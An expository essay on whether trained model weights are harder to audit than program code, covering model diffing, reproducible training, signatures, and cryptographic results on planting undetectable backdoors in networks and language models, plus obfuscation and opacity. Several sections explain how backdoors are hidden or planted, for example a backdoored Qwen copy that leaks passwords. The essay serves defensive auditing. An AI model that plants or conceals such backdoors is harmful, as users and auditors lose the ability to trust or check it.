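All these comparisons assume that the earlier version is sound. If last year's loan program already accepted 1011, this year's diff won't show it. Petrowitsch and colleagues state this assumption, and Shenoy and colleagues measured what happens when it is false. When they planted a behaviour after training their adapter, the altered model reported it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they built the adapter from, the rate was 8% to 10%.

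Someone who receives the first release of a program has no earlier version to compare it with, and must read all of it or trust the people who did. But a program's history usually survives as a series of small changes with stated purposes. A model trained from scratch began as random numbers, so a diff against its starting point covers the whole model. Developers can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, but a single training step can change nearly every weight, and the closest thing to a stated purpose for that step is the batch of examples that caused it.

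Sometimes a publisher doesn't name a model's predecessor. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that checks whether two models have a common origin. It compares their designs and, if necessary, their weights, including the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different words. These relationships tend to survive fine-tuning. According to Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA*, the program was right about 96.4% of 111 pairs, and all four related pairs it missed involved extreme alterations, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4. An auditor who finds a related model this way can compare the two, though both may have the same fault.

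Auditors can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, by training a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of their activations. Two independent developers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor, but their models also differ in many innocent ways.

### Rebuilding a binary and repeating a training run

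An auditor can compare a program's binary with its source as well as with the previous version. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Programmers have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, which many tools write into the file. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can rebuild the large majority of its packages this way. If several people who don't trust each other compile the source and all get the published binary, a user can rely on reviews of the source without trusting whoever compiled that binary.

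The guarantee covers only the files and tools used in the build. Rebuilding xz from the release package would have reproduced its backdoor, while building from the public repository would have produced a different binary. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, as in Thompson's attack, they will all reproduce the same compromised program.

To repeat a training run exactly, an auditor would need the training data in its original order, the training code, the random starting weights and every later random choice. Few developers publish all of this. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) are an exception. For the family of small models in *Pythia*, they released the data order and 154 checkpoints per model.

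The arithmetic must match too. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units, and different models of processor split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so two runs gradually diverge.

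*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this problem at a small scale. The trainer calculated with extra precision, rounded the results and recorded how it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor who followed that record got identical weights on three kinds of graphics processor. The largest model tested, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, far fewer than current models have.

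Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original. An auditor can instead start from saved checkpoints and repeat only some of the intervals between them, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). This works well against a trainer who faked much of the run. If the trainer tampered with only one of 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated ten chosen at random would have a 1% chance of catching the tampering.

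Even if an auditor could reproduce a network's training perfectly, they would learn less from it than from a reproducible build. The source of the loan program contains the line that creates the exception, and compiling is supposed to preserve that line's effect. The code that trains a network describes how to adjust weights, and it would look much the same whether the network learned honest lending or the exception, so if the rule is stated anywhere, it is in the training data.

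Training data is readable in principle, but there is far too much of it to read. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. A search can find poisoned examples only if the auditor knows what they look like. The model in the Minder study that expressed a love of cats had learned to do so from sequences of numbers in which no reader would have noticed any link to cats.

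Comparing the models sometimes reveals more than reading the training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with them. With the adapter attached, seven of the nine models disclosed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, though none mentioned the cipher.

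### What a signature settles

Most organisations can't repeat a training run, but they can check the publisher's signature on the weights file. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed this exact file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check works as well for weights as for code and doesn't require understanding the file.

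Scovetta (2026) announced the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security quotes the guidance's rule as "establish provenance before behavior" and reports that organisations should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Checking the signature before testing makes sense because tests of the original are weak evidence of how an altered copy behaves. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a quick trial might not reveal the alteration.

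ProjectDiscovery, a security company, cheaply made a backdoored copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The backdoor made the model reveal a project's passwords and keys. A user who checked the copy against a signature from Alibaba would have found that it didn't match. But if Alibaba had planted the backdoor itself, the signature would have been valid.

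Software has the same limitation. Jia Tan signed the xz releases that contained the backdoor. Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you if software is safe* (2026) notes more generally that a genuine update from a known vendor can still behave maliciously. A signature also authenticates only one file and its publisher. Cisco's *models dont have passports* (2026) points out that a model's publisher doesn't necessarily identify everything the model derives from.

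Users of a closed model have no file to check, but FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that a company's customers are getting the model the evaluator tested. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system works on a model with 400 billion weights, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Generating the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, which is too much for everyday use but may be acceptable for occasional checks. The proof shows only that the provider ran the stated weights, so a backdoored model can pass.

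## When the author has hidden something on purpose

A publisher who plants a backdoor can also try to make the file unreadable before signing it. An auditor with white-box access hopes to learn more by reading the file than by running it, but the publisher may be able to remove that advantage. Cryptographers have studied this possibility for ordinary programs since 2001 and for neural networks more recently.

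### The limits of perfect obfuscation

The random names and fake branches in the experiments on student programmers are common forms of program obfuscation. They slow readers down, but they aren't guaranteed to stop a more patient reader or a better tool.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, defined what a perfect guarantee would be. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially longer and slower. O(P) must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can compute from O(P), another efficient algorithm could compute just by running P. For yes-or-no questions, every efficient analyst A must have a matching efficient tester S for which this difference is negligible:

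```
| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - Pr[S(P as a black box) = 1] |
```

The tester knows the length of P but never sees its code. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as programs get longer.

If such an obfuscator worked on every program, a lender could hide a 64-digit code in the loan program, and a bank that held the file would be no better off than one that could only submit applications. Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. Their proof starts with two small programs, in which SECRET and REPLY are random strings of, say, 64 binary digits:

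```
def c(x):
    return REPLY if x == SECRET else 0

def d(program):
    return program(SECRET) == REPLY
```

A tester who can only run the programs gets 0 from c every time unless they guess SECRET, and a billion guesses have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of success. Running d doesn't help, because d returns True only for a program that turns SECRET into REPLY, and the tester has no such program to give it. Somebody who holds both files can give c to d as its input, and d returns True. If the author had replaced c with a program that always returns 0, d would return False, so somebody with the files can distinguish the two cases, which the tester can't do. Obfuscating c makes no difference, because the obfuscated version still turns SECRET into REPLY, and d checks nothing else.

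An author can merge c and d into one program with an extra input that selects between them, and an analyst can then run this program on its own text. The argument is harder for circuits, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, too few to hold its own description. Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the analyst run the check one gate at a time on encrypted values. This encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Any efficient obfuscator could be used to build such functions, so the conclusion that no efficient general-purpose obfuscator exists doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

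If factoring certain large numbers is hard, the theorem also covers constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron. So under the same assumption, no method can perfectly obfuscate every neural network, even among networks with few layers.

The theorem gives an auditor limited reassurance. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the programs in their proof are contrived, and an author may still be able to hide many other programs. They mention work on obfuscating point functions, which return 1 on exactly one input. The exception in the loan program is very similar because a single code triggers it, so the simplest kind of backdoor is among the few things cryptographers know how to hide.

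### The black-box hypothesis

Rice's theorem suggests that the only useful thing to do with an arbitrary program is to run it. Barak and colleagues conjectured a similar limit for circuits, which they called a scaled-down Rice's theorem. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property of any circuit by reading the circuit, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it by running the circuit, knowing only its size. The property "outputs 1 when all inputs are 0" fits this conjecture, because a single run on that input decides it.

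Perfect obfuscation would have proved the conjecture, because reading an obfuscated circuit would reveal only what running it reveals. Barak and colleagues instead used the impossibility proof to refute a variant in which the analyst knows in advance that the circuit belongs to one of two special groups. They built the groups from circuits that no one can obfuscate. If one-way functions exist, anyone with the file can work out which group a circuit belongs to, but someone who can only run the circuit can't. They could not settle the original conjecture, which requires the algorithm to be right about every circuit.

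*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the original conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis and examines what would follow if it were true or false. A tester needs about 2ⁿ runs to establish that a circuit with n inputs never outputs 1. If the hypothesis is true, reading the circuit provides no efficient shortcut, so no polynomial-time method can decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1. That problem, Circuit-SAT, is NP-complete, so a proof of the hypothesis would also prove P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

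Disproving the hypothesis may be very hard too. Suppose somebody discovered a fast way to read a loan program and decide whether its number of improper approvals is even. Testing can't do this quickly, because a single missed approval changes the answer. The discoverer could use the method to solve logic puzzles like the 3-SAT formula that opened the exception in an earlier loan network:

1. Add random conditions to the puzzle by a standard method. If the puzzle has solutions, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one survives. If it has none, none can appear.
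2. Write a loan program whose exception opens for every code that solves the new puzzle.
3. Apply the reading method. One solution produces three improper approvals, which is an odd number, and no solution produces none, which is even.
4. Repeat with fresh random conditions until the chance of a wrong answer is tiny.

Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to other properties. For each of these, there is some fairly simple function where changing any one of a huge number of outputs changes whether the function has the property. A fast reading method for such a property would make Circuit-SAT much easier than most computer scientists expect. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is at least somewhat easy. The question was still open when they wrote.

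Whether the hypothesis is true or false would not settle what an auditor can learn from a particular file. The hypothesis concerns methods that work on every circuit, so even if it is true, anyone can read the trigger from the second row of the hand-written loan network. If it is false because of some unusual property, finding improper approvals could still be slow. The hypothesis applies equally to loop-free programs and forward passes.

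### A weaker guarantee that may be achievable

Barak and colleagues also proposed indistinguishability obfuscation, which their theorem does not rule out. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Suppose a lender wrote the loan program twice, once with a separate step labelled as an override and once with the logic scrambled together, and padded the two versions to the same size. After obfuscation, an auditor couldn't tell which version the lender had started from.

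The definition does not directly cover programs that compute different functions, such as the honest loan program and the backdoored one. With a four-digit code, no obfuscator could hide the difference, because an auditor can try all 64 applications. However, Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is essentially as good as any other obfuscator. If another method could hide whether a program contains an exception for a 64-digit code, an indistinguishability obfuscator would hide it too, provided the author first padded the program to the length of the other method's output.

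An extremely slow indistinguishability obfuscator replaces a circuit with the first one, in alphabetical order, that has the same size and computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore become identical. Cryptographers have since proposed obfuscators that run in polynomial time, and one of the results on neural networks is based on these.

### What researchers have proved about networks

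*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell approvals. The bank's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the scheme, because such alterations almost never occur by chance.

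"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only run the models can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the architecture, weights and training data. Under both definitions, a search with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

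The black-box result applies to every classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one without the key. But the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who opens the file.

The white-box result covers two simple designs. The first, random Fourier features, passes the input through randomly chosen waves and trains a simple classifier on the results. The second is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or finding a pattern planted in random data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

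Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This conclusion is broader than their white-box theorems, which don't cover deep networks or transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, in the Fourier version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model even more than the key's owner can. The tampering would therefore give the company no special power, even though the bank couldn't detect it.

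*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves white-box undetectability for deep networks trained by any method. The developer must run the trained network through an indistinguishability obfuscator, and the proof assumes that such obfuscators and one-way functions exist. The proof compares an obfuscated backdoored network with an obfuscated honest one, so it applies only if honest developers obfuscate their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to do this, since obfuscation could protect trade secrets and private training data.

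Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The theorem then covers models closer to the ones people use, but publishers of open-weight models don't normally obfuscate them this way. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

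Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which they call statistical. The honest and dishonest training processes produce almost the same probability distribution over weights, so even an auditor with unlimited computing time could hardly distinguish them. If the first layer turns n inputs into m values, any test can flag backdoored models more often than honest ones by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million inputs and 100 values, that is about one percentage point.

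The owner of this backdoor can use a secret to take any input and find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. This is a narrower power than being able to approve any loan. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find any such pair. In tests on single layers, the best of three search methods found pairs whose outputs differed by more than a hundred million times as much as those of the owner's pairs. The researchers note that an honest developer could use the same secret to prove who trained a model.

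The proof requires three things of the network:

- Its first layer multiplies the input by random numbers that training never changes, and produces fewer values than it receives.
- Its later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Language models don't meet the first condition, because training changes their first layer. Even an ordinary image classifier usually fails the second, because it has to reduce its values to a few categories.

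In a small trial on pictures of clothing, the researchers built a network that met all three conditions. A simple classifier using its outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the conditions and still learn something useful. But the network had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer values, which makes √(m/n) 0.57. At that size, the theorem hardly limits what an auditor could detect, and the researchers leave a precise estimate to future work. They also acknowledge that the backdoors in their single-layer tests are too strong for the statistical guarantee to cover, although detecting them might still take too long in practice.

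### Hiding a behaviour in an ordinary program

None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary trained language model, and the most general of them relies on a technique for obfuscating programs. Kalavasis and colleagues convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. An author could use the same technique on a loan program. The bank would then have no better chance of telling the honest version from the backdoored one than it would with networks.

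Ordinary cryptography can stop anyone but the attacker from using a program's backdoor. Even somebody who understood every instruction of the xz backdoor could not have triggered it without the attacker's key. Understanding the code did show that the backdoor existed, but proper obfuscation could hide that too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. It could replace every staff code with 0000 before running the loan program. An exception for 1011 would then never trigger, and the program would approve exactly the applicants who passed both tests, because the honest rule doesn't use the code. If the exception were for 0000 itself, the program would approve everybody, and the bank would soon notice.

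Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence for classifiers, in which the bank adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise can mask the small alteration that activates the backdoor, but the bank needs to know roughly how large the alterations are. An attacker who expects the noise can design the backdoor to use larger alterations, and adding more noise in response may ruin the classifier's ordinary decisions. The defence is harder to apply to a language model, because the trigger could be in words that the model needs to process.

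Another option is to train the network further, which might disrupt a backdoor that nobody has found. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this training, but they leave open whether their white-box backdoors can.

The bank could also supervise the training. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on the company's choice of random numbers, so the bank could supply those numbers itself, or have several independent servers generate them jointly. The company would then have to prove that it had followed the agreed algorithm, and training with such a proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. This works best if the bank is only renting computers. If it also relies on the company's expertise to design the training, it has no agreed algorithm to check against.

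### Backdoors that arrive through training data

The theorems show that certain files can exist, but most backdoored files may be very different from them. In much of the research on language models, the attacker only adds poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that this method can't produce a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible for others to reconstruct.

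Each poisoned example's label depends on whether the example contains the trigger, and training succeeds if the model learns to follow the rule behind those labels. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. Training therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

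However, the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and an auditor with an unfamiliar file usually has none. It is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. And it doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or controls the random numbers, as in the cryptographic constructions.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical methods can often find traces of the poisoning. The cryptographic results therefore matter most when the auditor distrusts whoever trained the model. They give little reason to think detection is hopeless when the auditor trusts the trainer but worries that somebody slipped examples into the data.

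### Unreadability as a warning sign

Programs seem to keep one advantage over networks, because a reviewer can reject source code for being hard to read without working out what it does. Barak and colleagues reprint a winning entry from the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a Morse code translator that looks like random punctuation. No reviewer would mistake it for ordinary code. But practically every trained network is hard to read, so an auditor who applied the same rule to networks would have to reject nearly all of them.

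Some invented numbers show how useful the warning could be. Suppose one in 1,000 contributions to a software project is malicious. If half of the malicious contributions are unreadable but only 1% of the honest ones are, then about one unreadable contribution in 21 is malicious, which is a good reason to reject an unreadable contribution or ask for a clearer version. If all contributions are unreadable, the reviewer learns nothing from unreadability, and the figure stays at one in 1,000.

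The warning therefore depends on what honest authors usually do. Companies routinely sell binaries without names or comments, and some obfuscate them to protect trade secrets, so an unreadable binary is not very suspicious. Jia Tan hid machine code among xz's test files, where people expect unreadable data. A malicious author can also write readable code with misleading names.

An auditor may still notice if a network is unreadable in an unusual way. The Breakout networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote are mostly zeros, so nobody would confuse them with trained ones. A buyer could also refuse any network that had gone through an obfuscator, which would rule out the method of Kalavasis and colleagues. This would not help with the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues or those of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the weights look like those of honestly trained networks. To guard against these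 backdoors, the buyer could refuse any model whose trainer alone chose the random numbers.

A binary normally has source code behind it, so a bank buying an unreadable program can usually refuse to pay until it has the source and has rebuilt the binary from it. A trained network has no readable original. The bank could ask for a sparse network of the kind OpenAI trained, but training one takes much more computing power.

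The bank can refuse a network for its loan rule and insist on source code. Insisting on source code for a spam filter would help little, because the source would probably be full of fitted numbers, as it would be for a program that recognises handwritten digits.

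## Arguments that weights are harder in kind, and the replies

Perhaps the most natural reason to think that weights are harder to audit in kind is that nobody wrote any part of a trained network for a reason they could explain. Even a spam filter full of fitted numbers has a few lines that a programmer wrote for such a reason. This difference would remain even if computing power were unlimited and every author were honest.

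### What the author meant

In *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, wrote that programmers choose the behaviour of ordinary software line by line, but no human writes a network's weights, because there are too many of them. Karpathy was praising networks, but his description supplies one premise of the argument. The other is that reviewers catch hidden behaviour by comparing what a part does with what its author meant it to do. For example, a reviewer can catch a change titled "Tidy up the approval function" that makes loans depend on a staff code. If nobody intended a weight to do anything in particular, an auditor can't make that comparison.

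In the hand-written loan network, the multiplier for the code's second digit is −1, and its author could explain that value by saying that the trigger's second digit is 0. In the retrained version, the multiplier is −0.01, and the only explanation for that number is that it helped reduce errors on some set of examples.

One reply is that a program's author chooses how much of their intention to record. An attacker can give a malicious special case a harmless name such as `is_renewal`, a stripped binary keeps almost no names, and comments in AI-written code may describe a purpose that no person had. An auditor who distrusts the author therefore can't rely on names or comments.

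In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel describes programs in which the intention is missing, not just false. Climate models combine separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers often use kludges, local fixes with no basis in theory, to make them work together. Programmers know that the model fails without such a fix, but nobody can say what the fix represents in the climate.

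Genetic programming assembles programs from a large pool of fragments and tests them on a task. It then swaps pieces between the best programs, makes random changes and repeats the process. The result is a program, but no programmer planned its individual steps. Conversely, the Breakout networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote are weights, and each of their units has a planned job.

The obstacle this argument describes is therefore real, but it comes from producing something by search instead of design. It also arises for programs produced by search, so it isn't a difference in kind between weights and code. It still makes most networks harder to audit than most programs, because people usually design programs and train networks.

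### Opacity in simulations and in machine learning

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about the process that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "opacity" both for a property of an AI system and for the situation of the human who faces it. Humphreys defines it in the second sense, so a process can be opaque to one auditor and not to another.

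If the number of steps makes a process essentially opaque, then large programs and networks both qualify, and essential opacity is not a difference in kind between them. Producing one token with a model of 70 billion weights takes roughly one multiplication per weight, and a person doing one a second would need about 2,200 years. A laptop carries out billions of instructions a second, so checking one second of an ordinary program at that pace would also take decades. Humphreys was writing about essential opacity in simulations that people had programmed.

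A reviewer of a program can usually skip most of the execution steps, because one line of source code describes a million passes through a loop. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on which elements matter, which the definition does not specify.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time. He sets aside whether the cause is physical or a judgement that looking isn't worthwhile. A 50,000-line banking system would then be opaque to a manager who has to sign off on it today, but perhaps not to an auditor with six months. This makes opacity a matter of degree for both programs and networks.

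Creel thinks Humphreys overemphasizes speed, since a programmer can read the logs after a fast program finishes. But a complete trace might take more than a lifetime to read, and following one path isn't enough. An auditor could trace an application with the code 0000 through every line of the loan program and learn nothing about one with the code 1011.

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016): secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. The first two also affect programs, since a company can withhold its source code or its weights, and someone without technical training may be unable to read either. Burrell attributes the third to learning itself, which adjusts a very large number of values together without aiming at rules a person could state.

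That mismatch comes closest to a difference in kind, but it also applies to the Python spam filter, because its numbers were fitted to examples. Writing the filter in Python doesn't make those numbers easier to interpret.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency means knowing how its code does so, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A system can have any one of them without the others.

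| | Large climate model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Scientists know the outline, but kludges may change the algorithm | Developers know the learning algorithm, but mostly not the algorithm it produced |
| Structural | Programmers can map the parts, though size makes this difficult | An auditor can follow every operation, but not how the operations together produce the behaviour |
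| Run | Logs help, but hardware faults and odd data can go unnoticed | An auditor can record every activation, but may not have the training data |

Programs can fail all three tests. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can change stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this. A program that predicts reoffending from past arrests can inherit racial bias from policing, and neither the algorithm nor the code would show it.

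Creel does see an important contrast between large programs and deep networks. A map of the parts can explain a large program, but it isn't enough to explain a deep network, whose units are tiny, simple and numerous. An observer could trace an image through thousands of units and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. Researchers who look for features and circuits are trying to find larger parts that would make such a map useful. If they succeed, the contrast will shrink, so it is due at least as much to the limits of current tools as to the weights themselves.

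*On the opacity of deep neural networks* examines five properties that people have blamed for opacity, including size, continuous values, nonlinearity and the gradual way training builds a network. It matters which one is responsible, because restricting weights to two values won't help if continuous values aren't the cause. Comparing the written and trained Breakout networks gives a rough test. Both have the same architecture, and so the same nonlinear operations, and both accept continuous weights, yet models could translate the written one into an exact program. This is evidence against nonlinearity as the cause and for training. Size is harder to rule out, because nearly all of the written network's weights are zero.

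### Behaviour with no short description

A stronger claim is that some learned behaviour has no explanation short enough for anyone to read. The usual measure of an explanation's length is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given result.

Suppose the lender's code has 20 binary digits, so there are 1,048,576 possible codes. A table with one bit per code can record any set of codes that trigger the exception. If only one code triggers it, a line of Python can replace the table. But for nearly every possible set, the shortest description is about as long as the table itself. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible sets and too few shorter programs to describe them all, so fewer than one in 1,024 sets can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the table.

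A network trained on ordinary text may have learned an enormous amount of detail with little pattern, though not a random table. Shane Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The digit-recognition result suggests something similar on a small scale, since nobody has managed to write rules for what the trained network has learned beyond the average pictures. If no description of a model's behaviour is much shorter than its weights, a complete one would be as unreadable as the weights.

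This limit applies to code too. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translator, so a Python program with the same behaviour as the network would also have to be long. Legg's theorem covers every program that makes predictions, including those without a network.

Length is also a poor guide to legibility. A telephone directory has no short description, but anybody can look up a number in it. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines, but nobody knows whether it will ever stop.

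An audit may not need a complete account. Suppose h2 in the loan network came from a billion incompressible weights, but the last layer multiplied it by zero. The auditor could ignore those weights and certify that the network makes no improper approvals. The argument is stronger when the property depends on all the detail at once, as "never gives dangerous advice" probably does.

There is also no general way to prove that a particular network has no shorter description. The size of the file gives only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description, and no procedure can compute the shortest description of every file. Someone who fails to find a readable account of a model therefore can't tell whether none exists or they haven't looked in the right way.

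### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is betting that explanations do exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, Gowers would expect there to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

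Description length helps to define "outrageous". If each of the roughly 1,000 ten-bit statements had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck. Jacob Hilton of ARC uses this example to explain that such cases need no special reason unless there are many more than chance predicts.

In Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns the idea into a mathematical statement about reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

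- for every C with the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The case n = 10 shows why P would be an outrageous coincidence. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none would is roughly e to the power −1,024, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The advice string would encode a short explanation of this kind.

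An auditor's question can take this form, although the property looks artificial. For example, a circuit might take three n-bit strings x, y and z as input, where x is a staff code. The circuit leaves the input unchanged if x opens the exception, and otherwise flips every bit of z. An all-zero z therefore stays all zeros only if x opens the exception, so the circuit has property P exactly when no code opens it.

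Neyman first tried simpler versions, including one about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle that version by testing a few random inputs, without an explanation. A constant output also wouldn't be surprising, since many random circuits have one. He chose reversible circuits because computer scientists expect random ones to behave like random shuffles.

If the 99% were 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. It would mean that the absence of an exception always had a short proof. The 99% version is weaker because it lets V accept some circuits that lack the property.

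An auditor has reason to worry about that allowance. Among circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest, about 37% have the property by chance. V must accept all of those, and Neyman expects it to do so just by detecting the unchanged bits. It would then also accept the other 63%, which don't have the property. Even if the conjecture is true, V wouldn't certify that a network has no backdoor.

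The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice, or that a person could understand it. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, even if people can't read them, for tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures or detecting when a network produces an answer by an unusual route. ARC is interested in trained networks because they make far fewer errors on their training data than random networks do, which is surprising enough to call for an explanation.

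If the conjecture were false, every fast verifier would either miss some circuit with the property, whatever short advice it received, or accept more than 1% of random circuits. So there would be no general format for short, checkable explanations of this kind of regularity. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. It also allows that the exact statement could fail for a technical reason unrelated to explanations.

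Refuting the conjecture wouldn't show that trained networks lack explanations, because the counterexamples might be contrived circuits that training never produces. It also wouldn't show a difference in kind between weights and code, since loop-free programs and forward passes both translate into circuits. A refutation would also be difficult. Assuming that nearly all random circuits lack the property, the conjecture would be true if NP equalled coNP, so disproving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

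There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that when ARC built small circuits with the property, using a method a reader had suggested, the reason they had it was immediately obvious. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given an extra assumption. A set of personal notes, *refuting NCP*, predicts that the principle holds for many "squishy", roughly compressible systems but not in general. An auditor could reasonably take this position too, hoping only that trained networks are among the systems for which the principle holds.

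The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's attempt to understand a network's outputs better by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. Success would be valuable for finding backdoors, which random inputs almost never trigger.

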